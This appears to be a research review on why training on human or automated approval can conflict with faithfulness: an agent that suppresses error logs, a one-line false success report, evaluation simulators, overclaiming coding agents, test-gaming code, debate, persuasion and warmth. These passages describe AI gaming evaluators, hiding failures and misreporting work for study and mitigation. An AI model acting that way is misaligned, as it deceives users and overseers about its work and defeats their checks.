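3. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the policy that is best. So the gap between apparent and true return is larger for the policy that looks best.
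4. By the equation in step 2, this gap can be larger only if the average overestimation error is higher or the average underestimation error is lower. Together with the inequalities in step 3, a higher overestimation error is deceptive inflation and a lower underestimation error is overjustification.

The theorem describes what must happen when the two policies differ, but it doesn't prove that they do, so it doesn't establish a strict conflict. The outcomes it describes also don't always involve a loss of faithfulness. Overjustification can leave the rater with a more accurate picture of worse work, so the conflict there is between the work's apparent quality and its actual quality.

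Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a bound on the loss in true return. If a worse policy looks best to raters, its gap between apparent and true return must exceed the best policy's gap by at least the true return lost by choosing it. A large loss is therefore possible only if the raters' judgments are far off.

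### An agent that hides an error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer. It installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. Success with CUDA earns another 10 points, and failure loses 5. Normally the log records either result, but the agent can also suppress error messages, so that the log still shows a success but not a failure. The user dislikes hidden failures, so each one loses 6 points instead of 5.

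A log that mentions only the drivers is now ambiguous. The agent may have stopped after installing them, for a return of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a return of −5. If the rater considers these equally likely, the log has an apparent return of −2. A visible failure has a return of −4, so hiding the failure looks better to the rater.

The table compares the agent's three options after it has installed the drivers. "Suspicion" is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers.

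| Policy | True return (50% chance of success) | Apparent return (50% suspicion) | True return (10% chance of success) | Apparent return (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With a 50% chance of success, normal logging is best, but suppressing errors looks best to the rater. Suppressing errors is deceptive inflation here because it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. The user loses only half a point of true return.

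A more suspicious rater can prevent this. The system no longer benefits from hiding a failure once the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for a hidden failure. Here r is 1, so the threshold is 83%.

But suspicion also penalizes an agent that was right to stop. With a 10% chance of success, the agent should leave CUDA alone. A rater with 90% suspicion gives that choice an apparent return of −4.4, so training favors an attempt with errors left visible, which will probably fail but shows that the agent hid nothing. This is overjustification: the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0, but the true return falls from 1 to −2.5. If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes training choose to stop. An attempt with suppressed errors either succeeds visibly or leaves the same log as stopping, so on average it always looks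 better than stopping.

In Lang and colleagues' other main example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The normal log mentions NumPy only if its installation fails, so a silent log can mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. The agent can also turn on detailed logging, which proves a success but annoys the user. With a 50% chance of success and a one-point penalty for the detailed log, installing NumPy with the normal log is best. But if the rater is more than 30% confident that silence means success, stopping after Python looks best, because it produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure. If the rater is less confident than that, detailed logging looks best.

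Sometimes no way of rating the observations would make the agent prefer the right action. One of Lang and colleagues' abstract examples can be illustrated by an agent that can leave a bug alone, fake a repair or attempt a real one. A fake repair looks identical to a successful real one, but a real attempt occasionally fails and visibly leaves the bug in place. If the rater scores apparent repairs above visible bugs, faking scores best because it always looks like a repair. If the rater scores them lower, leaving the bug alone scores best. The real repair ties with the alternatives only if both observations get the same score.

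Lang and colleagues checked their two software examples with a simulated rater. They calculated the rater's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible outcomes, fitted a reward model to those probabilities and computed the best policy under that model. In the CUDA example, the learned behavior changed exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, it matched the theory in all but four of the settings they tried. These experiments involved no human raters or language models, so they can't show how often real raters make such mistakes.

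### A rater who knows the policy

Average apparent return equals average true return if the rater knows the agent's policy exactly, knows how the environment responds to every action, and updates by Bayes' rule. Such a rater's expectations, averaged over everything the policy might produce, equal the true average. Lang and colleagues note that this rater wouldn't need to see the work.

In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, a rater who knows that the agent always suppresses errors would take a silent log as proof of failure. The apparent return of the error-suppressing policy would fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3, and normal logging would rank higher with 3.5.

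Even this rater can misjudge individual cases. Suppose the agent stops after the drivers half the time and otherwise tries CUDA with errors suppressed. One in three silent logs then comes from a hidden failure, so the rater values every silent log at −1. That value is 2 points too low when the agent stopped and 4 points too high when it hid a failure. The errors cancel on average because the agent stops twice as often as it hides a failure.

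Lang and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic. Ordinary training doesn't fit them either, because a fixed reward model doesn't adapt when the policy changes.

### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

Developers might instead keep the imperfect rater and correct the feedback for what the rater believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers knew that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could count the approval in favor of grasping.

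Lang, Foote and colleagues prove how much a developer could learn in this way from unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs. The comparisons determine the true returns up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the returns, within the assumed reward structure, that no amount of feedback can reveal because they leave the rater's expected return the same for every observation.

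The NumPy example has no ambiguity, so correct modelling solves the problem. The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The comparisons therefore reveal only an average value for the two outcomes. If the rater considers them equally likely, the feedback is the same whether each is worth 10 points or one is worth 20 and the other nothing. A learner that assigned 20 points to success with suppressed errors would train the agent to suppress them.

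The table shows which option each kind of training chose in the simulations.

| Example | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the rater's beliefs | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% hidden failure | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% hidden failure | Normal logging | Stop | Stop |
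| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% success | Stop | Normal logging | Normal logging |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% success | Detailed logging | Normal logging | Normal logging |

Modelling the rater's beliefs gave the best policy in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the ambiguity remained. They also construct a case where some returns that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than uncorrected training does.

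When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But the beliefs are hard to specify, because nobody forms probabilities over every possible state of a computer. Lang and Forré therefore describe the rater's beliefs through a limited number of features, such as whether the program works. They prove that a developer doesn't need the rater's exact features if the features in the developer's model can represent everything the rater's can and leave no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal features, but haven't tested this.

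### Asking the system what it knows

A developer could also ask the system directly, since it saw everything. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge": how to train a system to report what it knows even when the people training it can't observe the answer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the environment as a network of causes and effects, and the system's beliefs as its own version of that network.

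Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the system's own model, given what the system observes. A system is honest only if all its answers are, including those it would give if circumstances were different. In the running example, the evidence makes A 70% likely, so "A" is the honest answer for a system with an accurate model, although it is false 30% of the time. "B" is dishonest even when it is true. They consider only answers that name a single value, so a system can be honest by their definition without reporting the 70% probability.

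Honesty and truthfulness coincide if the evidence settles the question and the system is capable enough. Friedl and colleagues rely here on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who proved that any system able to adapt nearly optimally to every change in its environment must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of it. Even when the evidence leaves some doubt, a reward for true answers favors honesty, because the system's best guess is the answer most likely to be right. An infallible evaluator could therefore reward honesty without access to the system's beliefs.

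### Mistakes that a system can predict

Real evaluators make mistakes, and a system is rewarded when its answer matches their judgement. An evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, given what the system observes, the most probable judgement differs from the most probable truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every system that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. They call such a system an "evaluation simulator" because, on the questions where these mistakes occur, it gives the answer the evaluator will probably accept.

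Suppose the rater in the running example reads only one of the documents, and that one favors B. The system has read all of them and can predict that this rater will accept "B" 90% of the time. "B" then earns an average reward of 0.9, and the honest answer "A" earns 0.1.

Random mistakes needn't have this effect. If the rater looks up the correct answer but records it wrongly one time in five, regardless of the question, "A" earns 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 and "B" earns 0.38. The errors make the feedback noisier, but answering honestly still earns the most.

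If the system can learn the evaluator's mistakes, reward and honesty strictly conflict, but perhaps on only a few questions. The system can still answer honestly wherever the evaluator's probable judgement matches the probable truth. It counts as dishonest because the definition doesn't allow even one dishonest answer.

The proof also assumes that the system's answers don't affect the rest of the environment, and that its best policy depends on the environment. Friedl and colleagues need these conditions to conclude that the system has an accurate model of the environment and so doesn't believe the answer it gives. Without these conditions, the system would still get the most reward by matching the evaluator, but it might share the evaluator's mistake and believe its own wrong answer.

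### Perfect feedback without a guarantee

Developers could avoid learnable mistakes by training only on questions that the evaluator judges correctly. They might, for example, train a system to check code using programs that human engineers can assess, and hope that it also reports bugs too subtle for any engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that this can't guarantee an honest system if the evaluator would make mistakes on some questions outside the training set.

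The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator would accept. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, both goals favor the same answers, so a system that pursues either one gets full reward. But on the subtle bugs, a system that aims to match the evaluator would call the faulty code correct. If the training method could produce any system that gets full reward, it could produce this one.

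This result shows that full reward in training doesn't guarantee an honest system, but it doesn't prove a tradeoff between approval and honesty. The honest system and the evaluation simulator both get full reward, so reward can't distinguish them, and honesty doesn't reduce approval during training. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce the simulator instead of the honest system.

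The conclusion depends largely on the assumption that training is "indifferent" between systems that perform equally well, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. The theorem would not apply to a method known to favor honest systems. In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues describe the result as covering feedback-based training "that depends only on agent behaviour", but a method that scores only behavior could still favor some systems over others, for instance because it tends to learn simpler rules. They also suggest using feedback from interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings and might distinguish two systems that behave identically in training.

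A tradeoff can arise later if developers use the same evaluator to train the system on the harder questions. The evaluator's mistakes then affect the reward, and if the system can predict those mistakes, honest answers no longer get the highest reward.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables. A very capable system might use concepts that people lack, and it may then be unclear what an honest answer to a person's question would be.

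### Agents that report on their own work

Lang and colleagues assume that the rater's observations depend only on the state of the environment. This excludes agents that tell the rater what they have done, such as one that manages a client's money and falsely reports that it is growing. Li and colleagues include such cases by letting observations depend on the whole record of states and actions. The inequality still holds, because its proof only compares apparent and true returns, regardless of where the observations come from.

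The incentives can become much stronger, however. Suppose the agent in the CUDA example suppresses all logging and writes a one-line report, which is all that the rater sees. After a failure, the agent can admit it, for a return of −4, or claim success. If the rater thinks the claim is true with probability c, and a failure behind a false claim costs as much as any other hidden failure, the apparent return is

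11c − 5(1 − c).

This exceeds −4 whenever c is above 1/16, so even a rater who gives the claim a 7% chance of being true rewards it more than the admission. Skepticism also hurts agents that tell the truth. If c is 50%, the rater values an accurate report of success at 3 points instead of 11, and the agent may be rated higher if it spends time producing proof that the user doesn't want.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as "overclaiming" if its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that the evidence in its own context contradicts, such as claiming to have read a file it never opened. This definition concerns faithfulness to the evidence, so applying it doesn't require deciding what the agent believes. A blurred photograph has permanently lost information, but an agent's tool records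 often still contain what the rater didn't see, so a developer could remove this conflict by checking them.

An agent that acts over many steps can also take early steps that help a later report mislead. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so it can reinforce a step, such as switching off a log, whose only benefit is that later work looks better. *MONA* (2025) proposes training the agent to maximize only the immediate reward for each step. That reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, so the agent can still learn useful plans, but a deception's later success does not reinforce the steps that led to it. The overseer must still be able to judge each step, and the training can still reward a false sentence in the final report, because that reward is immediate.

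Friedl and colleagues assume that answers don't affect the environment. This assumption is a poor fit for agents that both do tasks and report on them. A coding agent, for example, changes the files that it later describes, and its report may determine what people check next. Friedl and colleagues cite work that partly extends the underlying theorem to such cases.

An agent may restrict what people see to help them, rather than to win approval at their expense. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an assistant that shares its user's goals and can affect what the user observes. Such an assistant may hide some information to communicate something only it knows, to find out what the user wants, or because the user makes worse decisions with complete information. Hiding information for these reasons can benefit the user on balance, even though some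 useful information is lost, whereas hiding the error in the CUDA example lowers the true return.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends scoring an agent's report separately from the task, with each claim checked against the records. Judging the outcome alone isn't enough, because software tests sometimes passed when the agent hadn't achieved the result it reported. But if the score only penalizes false claims, an agent can score well by leaving things out or hedging everything. The study therefore suggests testing evaluators on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one hedged too heavily. If developers train agents against an automatic detector of false claims, the detector becomes the rater, and the agents may learn to exploit its mistakes.

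## When the conflict disappears

Approval and faithfulness strictly conflict only if more than a negligible share of prompts have no possible reply that is best on both. Developers can sometimes remove the conflict by allowing the system to give a new kind of reply. They can also change the scoring so that a faithful reply scores highest.

### Stating a probability

A restoration program must return a single image, so when the evidence fits many originals, it returns either a blurry average or a sharp guess. A text answer can state the posterior itself, as the reply "70% A" does in the running example. Training will favor that reply if the reward comes from a proper scoring rule.

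A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a score. It is proper if, whatever you believe, stating your true probability gives you the best expected score. Squared error has this property. Suppose A has probability p and the system states q. The error is (1 − q)² if A is true and q² if it isn't, so the expected error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The reply affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. In the running example, "70% A" has an expected error of 0.21, "90% A" has 0.25 and "100% A" has 0.30. Absolute error isn't proper because it favors claiming certainty, as the earlier comparison of error measures showed. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two recently proposed rewards for stated confidence aren't proper either,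 and one of them uses an absolute difference.

The proof assumes that someone learns the outcome and applies the rule. A proper rule makes honesty optimal for any p, even a badly mistaken one, so it rewards faithfulness to the system's own belief. The reply matches the evidence only if that belief does. The penalties for wrong answers discussed earlier reveal only whether the system's confidence is above some threshold, while a proper rule elicits the confidence level itself.

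A chatbot usually has to choose an answer as well as a probability. If the reward depended only on how accurate the stated confidence was, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) closes this loophole by adding one point for a correct answer and subtracting the squared error of the confidence. An answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the most likely answer earns the most. In the running example, "A, 70% sure" earns 0.49, "A, 100% sure" earns 0.40 and "B, 30% sure" earns 0.09.

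The logarithmic rule is proper, but it doesn't work here because its penalties have no limit. If we add it to one point for correctness, an honest answer earns less than zero on average whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. A model would then score higher by giving an answer it knew was wrong and saying so.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining several passages, some of which they had removed. With their reward, the model was nearly as accurate as with a reward for correctness alone (62.1% against 63.0%), and the average gap between its stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other question sets, the gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46. This is good evidence that accuracy and honest confidence can improve together, but the training used known correct answers and no human approval.

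### How readers treat hedges

Stated probabilities can still conflict with realism. If people writing on a subject give a probability in 10% of their answers and a system gives one every time, the total variation distance between the two distributions of answers is at least 0.90. The conflict disappears if realism is measured against text by forecasters who have the same evidence and routinely state their probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models must imitate human language to some degree for people to understand and trust their expressions of doubt. But ordinary language reports a posterior less exactly than a number does because, as *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes, readers differ widely in what they take a phrase like "very confident" to mean.

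The evidence on approval is mixed. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized hedges even on wrong answers. People seem to respond more sensibly when the hedges are in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only to the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed (79% against 74%). When the hedges followed the system's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 were on correct turns, and acceptance didn't change significantly for either correct or wrong turns. The samples were small, so a moderate loss of approval for correct answers remains possible.

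Raters can have a good reason to mark hedged answers down. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models' hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and their unhedged answers 40% of the time. A rater who can't check answers, and who scores them by how likely they are to be correct, should therefore give hedged answers lower scores. Training on those scores teaches the model to drop the hedge without making the answer more likely to be right. A rater who knew the model's policy would trust unhedged answers less once the hedges had gone, but a fixed reward model wouldn't adjust. In the same study, about 75% of wrong answers had no hedge, so the absence of a hedge was already a poor sign of reliability.

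### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a program. The program is sound if it rejects every wrong answer and complete if it accepts every right one. If it is both, and each accepted answer earns one point, the average reward equals the share of correct answers. The policy with the highest reward is then also the most accurate. Proof checkers come close to this ideal because they accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, but they don't check whether the formal statement means what the user intended.

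An incomplete check turns away some good answers, but every answer it rewards is still correct. An unsound check is more dangerous because it rewards some wrong answers. Software tests are usually unsound since, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes, code can pass all the available tests and fail on inputs that they omit. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on such checks.)

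Unsound tests don't create a strict conflict if they accept all correct code and the system can always write correct code. The conflict appears when correct code is hard to write. Suppose a system's honest attempts succeed 60% of the time and the tests catch all its honest failures, but the system can also write code that passes every test without solving the problem. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 and the trick earns 1, so the policy with the highest reward never produces correct code. If better tests catch the trick more than 40% of the time, honest attempts earn more and the conflict disappears. The tests have to catch the trick more often than honest attempts fail, so harder tasks need better tests.

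In experiments with deliberately flawed checks, training moved toward such tricks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a model with 4 billion parameters against weakened checks while an exact check scored every output. In every repeated run, training on one check that accepted too much led to a lower true reward than training on the exact check, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) varied how many prompts shared the same wrong but accepted answer, and found that this sharing could suppress or amplify the exploitation even when the rate of false acceptances stayed fixed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching, before training begins, for wrong answers that a check accepts, because optimizing against checks with realistic bugs in mathematics, code and tool use led to high rewards for incorrect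 outputs.

A sound correctness check doesn't measure approval, so two correct programs earn the same reward even if one is unreadable. Developers can still let human raters choose between them without making the result less correct.

### Debate between models

Many answers are too long or too vague for a program to check, but a second model may be able to show a human judge where the flaw is. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue about a question before a judge and rewarding whichever one wins.

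One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice, the first debater, claims to know how many primes there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million, and gives a separate count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is too, and Bob, the other debater, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits only one number remains, and the judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

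Irving and colleagues prove that debates of this kind, with optimal play, can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. A judge who sees one answer and its supporting argument can settle only problems in NP, a class that is almost certainly smaller. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read only a small part of the debate. For a calculation of s elementary operations, reading log₂(s) + 3 bits is enough, or 23 bits for about a million operations.

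If these theorems applied to real models, a debater would have to be right to win, and reward would no longer conflict with truth. But the theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes on the final small question. Irving and colleagues say that the method rests on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

That claim can fail when the debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, where a dishonest debater gives a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor of x. Both debaters can use a quick test to show that x isn't prime, so they know at least one of these claims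 is false. But Bob would have to factor x to find out which one, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, and an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited power. However, such a complete argument must exist, and the models must be able to write it. If human judgements are partly random, the theorem also requires a limit on how much the conclusion changes when the judgement probabilities shift slightly.

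*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement to write everything out. Alice breaks the claim into parts, and Bob gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and earns more the further off it is. If one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each part a probability of 0.9. Alice will probably pick a true part, where Bob is off by only 0.1. If Alice hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to at most 0.01, so obfuscation earns Alice very little.

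An honest Alice can win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Alice must also know whether each part is true. Correct arguments that depend on every detail may lose. The guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which the researchers fixed by changing the definition of stability.

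Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, get a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and find an error at least a quarter of the time, even if he doesn't know which ones are wrong. If Alice says that only 50 studies support the claim, a single error could reverse the conclusion, so the rules let Bob reject the argument as too sensitive.

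When each study's verdict rests on further claims, the debate repeats this step at the next level. With three levels and a one-in-four chance at each, one debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing a false claim, and about 190 debates give a 95% chance. Checking everything would take 99³ judgements, or about 970,000. Under this protocol, each debater's best strategy on every question is honesty, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only through answers to questions. More sensitive arguments will therefore always take more work to check, unless developers know something about how people reach their judgements.

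Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that the two models in a debate may differ in ability and may both be untruthful. They replace the debate with a single model that has to prove its claim to a checker. One version works if the conclusion would still hold if a small share of the human judgements were wrong, a requirement that resembles the stability condition. Another requires the judgements to follow a simple algebraic pattern, which seems more plausible for a database than for people.

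Debate helps a judge who can't follow the whole argument, but not one who reliably prefers the wrong answer when the debate reaches its last small question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list such errors as an open problem. The learnable mistakes that help an evaluation simulator score higher can therefore also help a dishonest debater win.

Experiments suggest that debate helps some judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single model argued for one answer, which is closer to ordinary human feedback, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that wasn't statistically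 significant.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed a little under half of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The critic helped only after the researchers limited the length of its responses, because in earlier trials it had learned to win by writing more.

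### Separating style from support

Developers can also split a reply into parts and score each part for a different purpose. Suppose approval depends only on the wording, faithfulness depends only on a separate confidence label, and the system can combine any wording with any label. Then combining the best wording with the best label maximizes both scores, so there is no conflict.

In the running example, the first rater gave "A" a score of 1 and "70% A" a score of 0.8. A system could write "A" and display "70%" beside it. If the rater scores only "A", the reply gets full approval, and the label has the lowest possible expected squared error. The conflict returns if the rater also dislikes the label and gives the whole reply 0.8. It also returns if users ignore the label, because they then believe "A" with certainty, which has an expected squared error of 0.30. The benefit depends on how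 people read such labels, which is why *When Should I Trust This?* compares percentages, categories and verbal labels.

Translators can do something similar. They can write "My teacher is nice" and add a note that the teacher is a woman, which keeps the English sentence natural and preserves the information in the German one. But the note makes the page as a whole less natural if ordinary English texts have no such notes.

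Giving the same reply two scores is different because it doesn't add any new replies. For the first rater, "A" is still better on approval and "70% A" is still better on error. If developers add the scores and give error a weight of w, "70% A" wins when 0.09w is more than 0.2, or when w is above about 2.2. Separate scores show developers what they are giving up, but they don't move the frontier.

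Separate scores can remove a conflict caused by the rating method. A rater who gives one overall mark may take fluent writing as a sign of good evidence, even when a plainer reply would satisfy the user just as well. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a rubric that scores honesty separately, from 1 to 5. An entirely wrong answer gets 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is not, while "I don't know" gets 3. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to write outputs that confused the model judging them, and a separate style check stopped this.

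Developers can also require every reply to pass a check for factual support and use approval only to choose among those that pass. In the first rater's case, only "70% A" passes, which lowers approval from 1 to 0.8. If the system can find another wording that this rater likes as much as a plain "A", such as "Most likely A, at about 70%", the requirement does not lower approval.

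## What has been measured in trained models and agents

Measuring a trained system's approval and faithfulness locates it in the attainable set but doesn't show how far it is from the frontier. If training raises approval and lowers faithfulness, the system may have moved along the frontier or between two points well short of it.

In the running example, the first rater gives "A" a score of 1, "70% A" a score of 0.8 and "B" a score of 0. Suppose a poorly trained system says "70% A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. Its approval is 0.48 and its expected squared error is 0.41. Further training replaces every "70% A" with "A" but leaves the "B" replies unchanged, so approval rises to 0.60 and the error to 0.46. This looks like a tradeoff, although a system that always said "70% A" would do better than both versions on both measures, with an approval of 0.80 and an error of 0.21.

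A single system that does better on both goals than a claimed frontier allows is enough to refute it, but measurements can't prove where the frontier lies. To estimate it, researchers need either many systems, as in the comparisons of super-resolution programs and translation systems, or a controlled sweep that varies only the optimization pressure and keeps the base model, evidence and raters fixed.

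A sweep still shows only what one training method can do. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, for example, adding a critic prevented the late drop in accuracy, so the training method caused the drop, not a frontier. Measuring human approval also requires scores from people. Shapira and colleagues varied the pressure in their sycophancy tests, but they used reward models for scoring.

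### Persuasion

The largest experiment on a related tradeoff measured persuasion, which differs from approval because an argument can change people's minds without their liking it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Persuasion was the difference between their average final rating and a control group's. Faithfulness to the truth was the share of a model's factual claims that a second model with web search rated as accurate. The second model's ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings (a correlation of 0.84).

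To make chatbots more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect (best-of-N selection). The researchers also fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
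|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection for persuasion, Llama 3.1 models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, same models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The first and third rows fit a tradeoff, but the second doesn't. Fine-tuning made the Llama models clearly more accurate without making them detectably less persuasive, so the original versions were probably well inside any frontier. The fourth row suggests that falsehoods don't persuade people better than true statements.

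The number of factual claims seems to matter more. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the most persuasive prompt asked for facts and evidence. With that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues find some evidence that inaccuracy is a byproduct of persuasion rather than its cause. For instance, the model may run out of facts it can state reliably.

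We can use their figures to estimate roughly how much persuasion the models would lose by being accurate. In the conditions they predicted to be most persuasive, the models shifted opinions by 15.9 points and made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or about 6.6, were inaccurate. If each claim really adds 0.3 points, dropping the inaccurate ones would reduce the shift by about 2 points. Replacing them with true claims would avoid this loss, but some political positions may have few true facts in their favor, and for those a model might have to be less persuasive to be accurate.

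### Warmth

Developers also train chatbots to sound friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on 3,667 replies taken from real conversations and rewritten by GPT-4o in a warmer style. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions with known answers.

Warm models had higher error rates than the originals on every set of questions: 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

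Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models made between 3 points more errors and 13 points fewer than the originals. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm style, or something that came with it, therefore seems to have caused most of the extra errors.

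But the training data suggest that warmth doesn't require this loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make each reply warmer while keeping its meaning and factual accuracy, and they checked a sample of 50. So a reply could usually become warmer without becoming less accurate, but the models trained on these replies learned to make errors elsewhere. The researchers suggest that people who write warmly often avoid contradicting others, and that models may learn both habits together. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect, and they propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

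The study also didn't measure approval. People rated the fine-tuned replies as warmer, but they may not have preferred them, especially if they knew which answers were wrong.

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much weight a model gives to honesty and kindness, using situations from an earlier psychology experiment. In one, someone asks an expert how a cake tasted. The expert's true opinion is a rating from one to five stars, and the model chooses what the expert would say from eight short phrases. The researchers then fit a formula that adds up three goals, each with its own weight: conveying the true opinion, making the listener feel good, and appearing to balance the first two in a certain way.

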